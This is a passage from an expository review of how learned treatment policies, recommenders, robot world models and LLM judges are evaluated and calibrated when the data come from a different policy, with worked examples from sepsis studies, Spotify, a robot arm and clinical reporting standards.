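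Gottesman and colleagues tried several estimators on policies learned from the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. The unweighted estimates spread over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the possible one, −100 to +100. The weighted estimates were more realistic, but they varied too much to establish whether the learned policy was better than the doctors' treatment, or even better than random treatment or no treatment.

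### Adding a model of outcomes

A doubly robust estimator reduces the dependence on matching records by combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, it is

value = average of [m(policy's action) + w × (outcome − m(recorded action))]

where m is the model's prediction for that patient. The second part corrects the model wherever the recorded action agrees with the policy. For a series of decisions, the method works backwards from the last step and uses the corrected estimate for the next step in place of the outcome.

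The estimator gives the correct answer if either the model or the weights are right. In the single-dose example, suppose the weights are right but the model wrongly predicts a 20 per cent death rate with the high dose for everyone. Mild patients did better than this and severe patients did worse. The weighted errors add 4 percentage points, which gives the correct 24 per cent. Now suppose the model correctly predicts 8 and 40 per cent, but the tester wrongly gives every treated patient a weight of 2. The errors cancel within each group, so the answer is still 24 per cent.

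In practice, both may be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues found that their outcome model was far too optimistic. Under their rewards, a value of about 50 meant that no patient died, yet some of the model's estimates were near 70. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors under the weighted doubly robust estimator, but this advantage disappeared under a weighted estimator that did not use the model.

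### Treatments that doctors rarely give

All these methods require overlap, which means doctors must sometimes have taken the recommended action in similar patients. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost no evidence about withholding it. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar criticism, that rare actions in very ill patients can have high estimated values that are mostly noise.

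Off-policy evaluation may fail to catch such a mistake. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critical patients. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from these patients, so most of those who died get weights close to zero, and the policy can score very well. For this reason, the paper omits statistical off-policy evaluation of its own sepsis policy.

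In a critique of the AI Clinician, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, when scoring this policy, the estimator discards everyone who received a drug, so the score describes only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

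In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues ruled out a simple bias towards no treatment, but conceded that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above the doctors. Patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations may be unusual in some other way. The team also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237 states, a matching action multiplies a record's weight by about 20 or more, and two such steps multiply it by about 400 or more. The team agreed that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

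### When sicker patients get more of the drug

The other main assumption is that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose the severity of sepsis is missing from the records in the single-dose example. All 1,000 patients now look alike, and half got each dose, so every treated patient has a weight of 2.

| Policy | Estimated deaths, severity recorded | Estimated deaths, severity missing | True deaths |
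|---|---|---|---|
| High dose for everyone | 24% | 33.6% | 24% |
| Low dose for everyone | 30% | 18% | 30% |

The actual death rate was 25.8 per cent. Without the severity data, a tester would conclude that giving everyone the low dose would prevent 78 deaths per 1,000 patients, when it would cause 42 more. Doctors gave most of the high doses to severe patients, who often died, so the drug looks harmful. More records would not correct the error, and neither would a doubly robust estimator, because its outcome model would also lack the severity data. The effective sample size would not reveal the error either, because it is higher for the wrong estimates (500) than for the right ones (320).

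Missing information can also make the doctors look worse than they are. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) points out that testers usually model doctors as choosing at random among the actions observed in each state. In the example, 27 per cent of patients would die if doctors chose between the doses by tossing a coin, but 25.8 per cent died under the real doctors because they could see who was severely ill.

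Sorting patients into states can discard information that the hospital recorded. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point, the resulting policies agreed with the original on 26 per cent of treatment choices. Komorowski and colleagues kept their own policy, the AI Clinician, fixed and tried 500 groupings for modelling the doctors' behaviour. The AI Clinician was clearly ahead in 66.4 per cent of them.

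### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add another, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. The OVISS study, published in 2025 by Kalimouttou and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to the narrower question of when to add vasopressin. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy favoured adding it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37.

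Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) review the study in *ABC'S of AI*. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91) if doctors had followed the policy. If 30 per cent of patients die under usual care, this would reduce deaths to about 26 per cent. The developers tested the policy on three outside data sets and varied many of their assumptions. But the records lacked information on several things that could affect both treatment and survival, including whether patients got the right antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

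The E-value measures how strong such a missing factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

OVISS reported an odds ratio of 0.81. When an outcome is common, analysts often use the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio, which here is 0.9. Because this is below 1, it must be inverted before using the E-value formula. The inverted ratio is 1.11, which gives the E-value of 1.46 that Murray and colleagues cite.

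An unrecorded factor such as late antibiotics could produce the whole apparent benefit if, after accounting for the recorded variables, it were 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment departed from the policy and also made death 1.46 times as likely. Associations of about 1.27 would be enough to move the upper end of the interval from 0.91 to 1. Murray and colleagues call the study's robustness moderate, but warn that fairly small unrecorded differences could influence the results. An E-value does not show that such a factor exists, but good teams may well both give antibiotics promptly and start vasopressin early.

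Murray and colleagues also question the rewards. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so enough small gains could in principle outweigh a death. The simple rules that OVISS compared with its policy were also weak. One called for vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose rose above 0.7, although guidelines mention starting it at 0.25 to 0.5.

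In randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the pooled risk ratio for death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). OVISS projected a larger effect, but those trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, not when. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial of timing, which assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of either 0.1 or 0.4. Better results at 0.1 would support starting earlier in general, but would not show that the OVISS policy picks the right moment for each patient.

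### A stricter procedure for diuretics

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent some of these problems in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They used a procedure called PROP-RL to learn a policy for when to give loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid through the kidneys, to hospital patients who needed oxygen. The policy made one yes-or-no decision a day for up to eight days, so records were much more likely to match it than in the sepsis studies.

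The team trained the policy on 29,765 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. They split the training data in ten ways and chose settings that worked well across all ten. They also tested different definitions of the states instead of fixing one in advance. During learning, they steered the policy away from actions that doctors rarely took and from situations with little data. Where the choice of action seemed to make little difference to survival, the policy left it to the doctor.

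The policy deferred in 36 of the final 60 states. In another 22, it recommended what most doctors already did. In the remaining two, it disagreed with the majority: it always recommended a diuretic, while doctors gave one about a third of the time.

| Test patients | Estimated deaths, doctors | Estimated deaths, policy | Reduction (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 points (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
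| 2,152 who entered either of the two states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8) | 550 |

The method's estimate of the death rate under the doctors' treatment equalled the actual rate, which is a useful check on the method. For all test patients, Lee and colleagues report a significant improvement (p = 0.03, one-sided test), but the usual 95 per cent interval for the improvement just includes zero. The evidence is stronger for patients who entered the two states where the policy disagreed with most doctors.

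The effective sample sizes are large because the policy rarely departs from usual care. Without the rule about deferring to doctors, every policy had an effective sample size below 10 per cent of the validation data. The other precautions also mattered. When the team kept the rule but used only one division of the data and one definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5 per cent, higher than the doctors' rate.

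None of this removes confounding. Patients in the two states had somewhat poor kidney function on average, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made doctors reluctant to give diuretics. But blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, varied at least as widely within each state as among patients in general. If doctors gave diuretics mainly to the patients with healthier kidneys, the drug's estimated benefit would include those patients' better survival, even though the hospital had recorded their kidney function.

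### Testing on a second database

Testing a policy on a second database can show that it depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping. The use of a second database was a strength of the AI Clinician's test, although the team had to exclude 331 of the 459 available intensive-care units because of poor data. But this kind of test can't detect a bias that the hospitals share. If doctors everywhere give more vasopressor to patients who look worse in ways that nobody records, the drug will look harmful in every database, and the agreement between databases will wrongly seem to confirm that it is.

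It can also repeat an error in the evaluation. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and tested it on 372 from eICU, a public database covering many American hospitals. They used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total reward under a policy. The policy's estimated value was higher than the doctors' in both databases, at 1.94 against 1.84 in MIMIC-IV and 1.82 against 1.71 in eICU.

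The doctors' values seem impossibly high. Patients scored 1 point for surviving and minus 1 for dying, and the version with extra rewards for improvement added at most 0.15 points a day for seven days. Since 38.6 per cent of the MIMIC-IV patients died, the doctors' average could hardly have exceeded 1.3. In eICU, where 32.3 per cent died, the limit is about 1.4. The policy's advantage appeared again in the eICU test, but so did this apparent error.

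A second database also becomes a weaker test as more researchers use it. By March 2019, well over a dozen preprints had used the AI Clinician team's sepsis data, according to Komorowski and colleagues. If 20 teams independently tested policies that were no better than usual care, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be 64 per cent. Later teams can also learn from published results which kinds of policy score well on the same data, so their test is not fully independent even if they train on other patients. In some cases the two databases may also share patients. For example, MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022 at the same Boston hospital.

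Developers sometimes also use the estimates to rank methods. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its sepsis policy had an estimated death rate 19.6 per cent lower than that of the best competing method. Choosing the highest-scoring policy favours policies whose performance is overestimated by chance, as happens when choosing the best of many cross-validated models.

### Showing the advice to doctors

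Prospective tests are rare even for models that only predict outcomes. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of such models for sepsis in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, and only three included a prospective evaluation. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Corticosteroids in septic shock* that no reinforcement-learning policy for giving steroids in septic shock has been shown prospectively to be clinically useful.

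In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report a randomised experiment with doctors instead of patients. Their system recommends fluid and vasopressor treatment based on what happened to similar patients. On the records of 6,928 patients, weighted importance sampling gave the system a significantly higher estimated value than the doctors. But the estimates slightly favoured the doctors, though not significantly, in some kinds of complex case where doctors are most likely to want advice, including patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

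The team then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to treat up to six complex patients described in writing. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. With a single recommendation from the system, they did so 56.3 per cent of the time, although the difference was not significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time.

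Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27 per cent of cases when they could see the recommendation, and in 8 per cent when they could not. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar but better treatment. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Off-policy evaluation assumes that physicians carry out every recommendation, so it would have badly underestimated how well these physicians did with the system's advice. With other physicians or better advice, it could overestimate how well they would do, since physicians can also reject good recommendations.

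The experiment measured agreement with experts, not patient survival. If the experts were wrong to reject a recommendation, following it still counted as a mistake.

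## Systems whose own choices change the data they are judged on

The learned sepsis policies had never treated anyone, so their testers had only the results of doctors' decisions. Once a learned system is running, its own choices determine much of the data. A music app collects responses only to the recommendations it makes, and a robot produces data only on the movements it tries. Developers usually check calibration under the policy running at the time. If they then change the policy, the same predictions may stop being calibrated, even though the users or the laws of physics have not changed. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with this problem in music streaming, robotics and the evaluation of language models.

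### Recommending what people would not find themselves

Spotify's home screen has room for only a few recommendations. A standard recommender picks the items a user is most likely to play, which favours items the user would have played anyway. A fan who checks an artist's page every week will find a new album without help, so recommending it to her takes a place that could have gone to something she would otherwise miss.

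Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, describe a system that predicts two probabilities for each pair of user and item:

p₁ = chance that the user plays the item if the app recommends it

p₀ = chance that the user plays the item if the app does not

The data for p₀ come from a holdback, a small random share of the user-item pairs that qualify for a recommendation. For these pairs, the app withholds the recommendation and records whether the user plays the item anyway. Records of other items that the app did not recommend would be a poor substitute, because most of them are items the app predicted the user would ignore.

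The effect of a recommendation would normally be p₁, the probability of a play with it, minus p₀, the probability without it, but Spotify measures the two over different periods. It counts plays within minutes or hours after a recommendation, but over two days in the withheld group, because people take longer to find something by themselves. Suppose 10 per cent of users play a recommended album within the hour and another 10 per cent play it later in the two days, while 15 per cent would have played it in two days without the recommendation. The recommendation raises the share of users who play the album from 15 to 20 per cent, but subtracting the measured figures gives 10 minus 15, or minus 5 percentage points.

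The system therefore uses the two predictions separately. It recommends an item only if

p₁ ≥ θ₁ and p₀ ≤ θ₀

where θ₁ and θ₀ are thresholds that the developers choose. Lowering θ₀ withholds more recommendations. (The paper's text describes the opposite, which contradicts its own formula.)

### Calibration at the two thresholds

These thresholds work as intended only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated. Suppose θ₀ is 30 per cent, and the model predicts a p₀ of 40 per cent for users who would play the item without a recommendation only 20 per cent of the time. The app will withhold the recommendation as unnecessary, although four in five of these users would not have played the item without it.

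Vlontzos and colleagues trained both predictions in one neural network. Most of the network learns from both groups of users, but each output learns only from its own group. On their calibration curves, p₁ is closer to the diagonal than the old production model's prediction, especially where the predicted chance is high. The curve for p₀ is also good, with small deviations at the top, which they attribute to the small size of the withheld group. They give no numerical measure of either curve. They suggest that learning from both groups helps the network separate a user's taste from the effect of the recommendation, but the improvement could also have come from having more data.

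A model that is well calibrated under the old policy can be poorly calibrated under the new one. Suppose the model predicts a p₁ of 20 per cent for a group that is half fans, who play the item 28 per cent of the time, and half newcomers, who play it 12 per cent of the time. While the app recommends the item to both, the prediction is perfectly calibrated. If the θ₀ threshold then removes the fans, only 12 per cent of the remaining recommendations lead to a play. Developers can detect this beforehand by drawing a separate calibration curve for the users the new rule would keep.

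Spotify tested the rule on millions of users for two weeks. Compared with the same model using only the p₁ threshold, the full rule made 7.1 per cent fewer recommendations (95 per cent interval 6.9 to 7.2). Time spent on recommended content changed by −0.37 per cent (−0.86 to +0.21). Even the largest loss in that interval is about an eighth of the cut in recommendations, so the removed recommendations had added little to that time. Both groups used the new model, so this comparison does not show whether its better calibration affected what people played.

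Vlontzos and colleagues also infer that about 93 per cent of the original recommendations reached people who would not otherwise have found the item. The test does not support this figure, because the team had set the thresholds partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations. Under their reasoning, a stricter θ₀ would have given a lower percentage.

### Conformal prediction

A robot's world model predicts what the robot's camera will show after a movement. A planner can use these predictions to choose the next movement. If the model's data came mostly from small, cautious movements and the planner chooses large ones, its prediction errors will probably be larger than the developers measured.

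For predictions like these, developers can check the calibration of intervals. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time, and its coverage is the share of outcomes it actually contains. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds intervals from past errors. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a fast version called split conformal prediction.

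1. Fit a model to one set of data.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of n other cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Add one infinite error to the list, to stand for the new case, whose error nobody knows yet.
4. Find the smallest error that is at least as large as 90 per cent of the n + 1 errors on the list.
5. Predict the new case, and extend the interval by that amount in both directions.

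If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the interval covers the outcome at least 90 per cent of the time on average. This holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be wide.

A new policy breaks the assumption that the cases come from the same source. Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each past error a weight:

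w = how common such cases are under the new policy ÷ how common they are under the old one

Suppose a robot pushes cups across a table, and its developers want 80 per cent intervals for where each cup will stop. They have nine past errors, six from gentle pushes and three from hard ones. A new planner will push hard two thirds of the time instead of one third, so each gentle push gets a weight of 0.5 and each hard push a weight of 2. The next push is hard, so the infinite error also gets a weight of 2, and the weights add up to 11.

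| Past error | Push | Running total, unweighted | Running total, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 mm | Gentle | 60% | 27% |
| 8 mm | Hard | 70% | 45% |
| 10 mm | Hard | 80% | 64% |
| 12 mm | Hard | 90% | 82% |
| Infinite | Next push | 100% | 100% |

The unweighted total reaches 80 per cent at 10 mm and the weighted total reaches it at 12 mm, so weighting widens the interval from 10 to 12 mm either side of the prediction. If the new planner only pushed hard, the interval would be infinite, because only the errors from the three hard pushes would be relevant, and they would account for just 75 per cent of the weight, less than the 80 per cent the guarantee requires.

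### The robot study

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this method on a published world model, which they left unchanged, and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm picking up, pushing and folding things. They imitated a change of policy by drawing the calibration cases mostly from small movements and the test cases mostly from large ones, where the model's errors tended to be larger.

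They tried the method with two sets of weights. They could calculate the first set exactly because they had created the shift themselves. For the second, they trained a classifier to tell whether a movement came from the old or the new policy. With equal numbers of movements from each, the weight is the classifier's odds that a movement came from the new policy, so an 80 per cent chance gives a weight of 4. Training the classifier requires data on which movements the new policy makes, but not on what happened after them.

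In the table, the size of the shift is the share of the old policy's cases that would have to change to match the new policy's. The intervals are nominally 90 per cent, and the allowed error is how far they extend from the prediction. The table leaves out results for the exact weights because they gave almost the same coverage as the learned weights (91.0 per cent at the largest shift).

| Size of shift | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, learned weights | Allowed error, unweighted | Allowed error, learned weights |
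|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 0.94 | 1.28 |

At the largest shift, the weighted intervals were 36 per cent wider than the unweighted ones. Most of this difference was unavoidable, because large movements are harder to predict. The unweighted intervals also shrank as the shift grew, because Mittal and Gupta made the old policy's movements smaller while making the new policy's larger. Weighting also made coverage vary more from one repetition to the next, because the 500 calibration cases had an effective sample size of only 73 at the largest shift.

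Analysts often cap large weights to make their estimates steadier. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rose to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8 per cent because large movements received too little weight. Mittal and Gupta prove that imperfect weights can reduce the guaranteed coverage by at most the gap between the real new policy and the one the weights imply. That gap was 0.9 per cent for the learned weights and 18.7 per cent for the capped ones.

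The test was much easier than a real change of planner would be. The calibration and test cases came from the same 192 movements, and the classifier's only input was the measure of movement size that the researchers had used to create the shift. A real planner would also put the robot in new situations, so the weights would have to account for both those situations and the planner's choice of movements.

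The guarantee also applies only to single predictions. If errors at different steps were independent, ten 90 per cent intervals in a row would all be right only about 35 per cent of the time. The guarantee is also an average over kinds of movement, so coverage could be 98 per cent for small movements and 80 per cent for large ones. It is an average over possible calibration samples as well, so a team with an unlucky sample may get less than 90 per cent. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses this last problem by aiming for a higher level than required, so that the team's own intervals very probably reach the required coverage.

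Weighting also assumes that a given movement in a given situation still has the same distribution of results. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies similar weights to label shift, where the frequency of outcomes changes instead. Neither kind of weight corrects for arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

### Calibrating an automatic judge

Developers of language models often compare policies, each a model with particular instructions and settings. Having people rate thousands of answers is expensive, so many developers use another language model as a judge. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose calibrating the judge's scores against a small number of trusted labels. They use labeled answers from a base policy to fit a curve that converts scores to expected labels. They then generate answers from each new policy,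 have the judge score them, convert the scores with the curve and average the results.

A calibration curve fitted to one policy's answers can be wrong for another's, even when both policies answer the same prompts. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to longer answers, and the base policy's answers that score 80 have an average quality of 75. A new policy pads its answers, and those that score 80 have an average quality of only 60. The curve fitted to the base policy still converts 80 to 75, so it overrates these answers by an average of 15 points.

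Landesberg and Narayan call this a transport failure and reserve "distribution shift" for a change in the prompts. Under the broader definition of distribution shift, it is a concept shift. As with the untested gene variants in warfarin dosing, the score leaves out something that affects the outcome and is more common in one population than in the other. Adding the missing information can help. When Landesberg and Narayan included answer length in the calibration, the share of policy pairs the method ranked correctly rose from 91.8 to 94.4 per cent.

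A policy that simply gives better answers can also make the calibration curve inaccurate. If good answers become more common, an answer with a middling score is more likely to be good than it used to be, by Bayes' rule. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with 9,999 pairs of answers, where the first answer was better about half the time. When they calibrated the judge on a sample where the first answer was better only 30 per cent of the time, they underestimated the share by 14 percentage points.

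### The residual test

To check whether the curve still works, the tester collects trusted labels for some of the new policy's answers and calculates the residual of each:

residual = trusted label − calibrated judge score

The average residual over all the new policy's answers is exactly the error in its estimated quality. The tester checks whether the average residual in the sample differs significantly from zero. If it does, the tester recalibrates the judge for that policy or reports no absolute score for it. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

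One study tested its method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Three other policies passed the test: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, and a larger Llama model. A fourth, which deliberately gave confusing and unhelpful answers, failed with an average residual of −0.31, where scores range from 0 to 1.

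With trusted labels for 5 per cent of the answers, the method ranked 99 per cent of policy pairs correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything, excluding the cost of the residual tests. Averaged over all sample sizes and shares of labels, it ranked 94 per cent correctly, compared with 91 per cent for raw judge scores. Calibration improved the absolute scores much more, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.025. Nominal 95 per cent intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value, while intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained it about 95 per cent of the time. The error and coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

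The trusted labels came from OpenAI's GPT-5, and the judge was a cheaper OpenAI model. If both overrate confident or elaborate answers, the residuals can average zero even though human readers would disagree with both. Landesberg and Narayan's test on programming tasks avoids this problem because its trusted label was whether the code ran correctly. In that test, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code, with an average residual of −0.065.

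As with tests of calibration for benefit, a pass is weak evidence when the sample is small. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 of them has a margin of error of about 0.04. The test could easily miss a bias of 0.03, which is larger than many differences between policies that developers want to measure. Errors can also cancel out, for example if the judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones. To catch this, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately for each tenth of the answers.

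They also tried to avoid generating new answers by reweighting the base policy's answers, as researchers did with the sepsis records. This ranked only 47 per cent of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, even though the effective sample size was above 80 per cent after they smoothed the weights. The base policy had rarely written the kinds of answer typical of the other policies, and reweighting could not add them. Running a new language model on old prompts is inexpensive and harms nobody, but the same cannot be said of trying a new sepsis policy on patients.

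### One judge for several models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives independent evidence that a judge's errors can depend on which model it is judging. In his study, the judge marks each answer right or wrong, and the analyst corrects the share marked right with the formula

corrected accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

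Sensitivity here is the share of right answers marked right, and specificity is the share of wrong answers marked wrong. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 for two models, but a specificity of 0.7 for model A and only 0.4 for model B, whose wrong answers sound more convincing. An analyst who has labels only for model A uses the judge's error rates on A to correct both models' scores.

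| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Marked right by the judge | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 60% | 80% |

Model B is 10 points worse than model A, but the raw marks make it look 10 points better. The correction divides by J, which is 0.5 for model A, so it doubles this false advantage to 20 points.

Fiedler found differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.18 on answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In mathematics, its J was nearly the same for both, at 0.64 and 0.67. A biology comparison that used shared error rates favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before sharing a calibration between them, although this uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

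### Which methods need fresh outcomes

| Method | What it needs from the new policy | Fresh outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking predictions against a randomly withheld group | The list of cases where it would recommend | No |
| Weighted conformal prediction | The situations it meets and the actions it chooses | No |
| Residual test for a judge | Answers with trusted labels | Yes |
| Live randomised test | Users' actual behaviour | Yes |

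Spotify could reuse its old data because the second threshold only removes recommendations. For the kinds of user who still get recommendations under the new rule, the old records already include plays with and without one. A rule that recommended items to people the old rule had excluded would require new outcome data. The new rule also stops producing data on recommendations to likely fans. If their habits change, Spotify can't measure how they now respond unless it keeps showing some of those recommendations at random.

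Methods that need no fresh outcomes cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs. If the robot's gripper wears out, the same movement will have different results, and the weighted intervals may be too narrow even if the weights are perfect. To check, the developers would have to have the robot make some real movements under the new policy and count how many outcomes fall inside the intervals. If the true coverage is 90 per cent, fewer than 84 outcomes out of 100 independent movements would fall inside only about 2 per cent of the time.

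## Reporting standards, local validation and monitoring after deployment

The robot's developers could check their intervals with a hundred new movements, but a hospital considering a risk model usually has only a published study. The hospital has to judge whether the study's results are believable, whether the model works on local patients, and later whether it still does. Clinical prediction researchers have written detailed standards for judging the study. Testing the model locally and monitoring it after deployment require staff and data that hospitals often lack.

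### What authors report and reviewers judge

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that authors should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. It covers regression and machine learning, and replaces a 2015 version written mainly for regression. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for anyone judging such a study, including a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. The reviewer answers 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its testing, then rates the risk of bias in the reported performance as low, high or unclear.

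| Topic | What authors report (TRIPOD+AI item) | What reviewers judge (PROBAST+AI question on testing) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Measures and plots used (12e), results with confidence intervals (23a), any recalibration (12f, 24) | Whether the performance measures were appropriate, for example calibration and net benefit (4.7) |
| Data sources | Sources for development and for testing, and how representative they are (5a) | Whether the sources were appropriate (1.1) and the patients representative (1.3) |
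| Validation design | Sample size (10), method of internal validation (12c), differences between development and test data (16) | Whether the test went beyond the training data (4.1), was large enough (4.2) and avoided leaks between training and test sets (4.5) |
| Clinical use | Purpose and users (3b), how developers chose any thresholds (15), handling of poor or missing inputs (27a) | Whether the inputs are available when doctors need the prediction (2.4), and whether the study matches the intended use |

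Several items address faults in the earlier cases. Item 6c covers the treatments patients received. Reporting these in the pneumonia study would have warned readers that hospitals were already treating asthma patients intensively. Question 4.6 is whether researchers repeated every modelling step inside cross-validation, which Chekroud and colleagues failed to do when they chose their penalty settings on the test folds.

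A "no" to one question does not automatically mean a high risk of bias. Moons and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a model from the quality of its test, because a careful test can give trustworthy figures for a badly built model.

A paper can follow the checklist and still describe a model with terrible calibration, as long as it reports that calibration clearly. Neither tool shows whether patients do better when doctors use the model, and Collins and colleagues list separate guidelines for trials that test this. Compliance would still be an improvement, since most studies of Epic's tools reported no calibration results. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for comparing the completeness of model reporting across fields.

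### How many patients a validation needs

Researchers can set the size of a validation study by deciding how precisely they want to measure calibration. The simplest target is the ratio of observed to predicted events. If a share φ of n patients have the outcome, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is about √((1 − φ) / (nφ)), so the study needs

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Suppose 5 per cent of patients die after an operation, and the hospital wants a 95 per cent interval that extends about 10 per cent either side of the ratio. The standard error must then be log(1.1) ÷ 1.96, or 0.0486. The formula gives about 8,000 patients, of whom about 400 would be expected to die. Narrowing the interval to 5 per cent either side would take about 31,000 patients.

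This checks only the average. To measure the death rate among patients with a predicted risk near 10 per cent to within 3 percentage points, the hospital needs about 380 such patients. If one patient in 20 has a prediction in that range, it needs about 7,700 patients in total.

A hospital that does 1,000 of these operations a year would take eight years to reach 8,000, and by then its patients and treatments would have changed. With one year's data, the interval would run from about 24 per cent below the ratio to 31 per cent above it. An interval that wide is enough to detect a large error, such as predictions twice as high as they should be, but not to show that calibration is good.

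### Validated for one place and time

Collins and colleagues state that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, and they use the word "evaluation" instead of "validation". Van Calster, one of their co-authors, makes the argument at greater length elsewhere. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure the same things in different ways, and both change over time, so a validation gives a result for one place and period. For example, the sepsis alert discussed earlier needed a different cut-off in each of four health systems, and SORT did well in Sweden after failing in New Zealand.

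*Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) proposes that hospitals repeatedly validate and fine-tune a model on local data. According to the paper, this may cost more than a single external validation followed by monitoring, but should produce a more effective product.

One objection to local validation is that hospitals lack the staff to do it for every tool. If a hospital uses 20 models and each yearly check takes an analyst three weeks, the checks take 60 weeks of work a year. A small hospital needs as many patients per check as a large one but has fewer, so its results would be imprecise even with enough analysts. Requiring every hospital to validate every model could leave small hospitals without useful tools.

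Requiring local validation only where it is needed would be more practical. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends it wherever the patients, equipment or workflow differ materially from those the developers used. Small hospitals could also pool their data, but each would still have to choose its own alert cut-off.

### What hospitals do

There is little recent evidence on practice. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 leaders of American health systems in May and June 2026. Of the leaders whose organisations used AI tools from outside suppliers, 92 per cent said they evaluated these tools. Only 44 per cent of leaders had a dedicated data platform or environment for testing, and 11 of the 27 named limited resources, budget, time or talent as a main obstacle to their AI plans.

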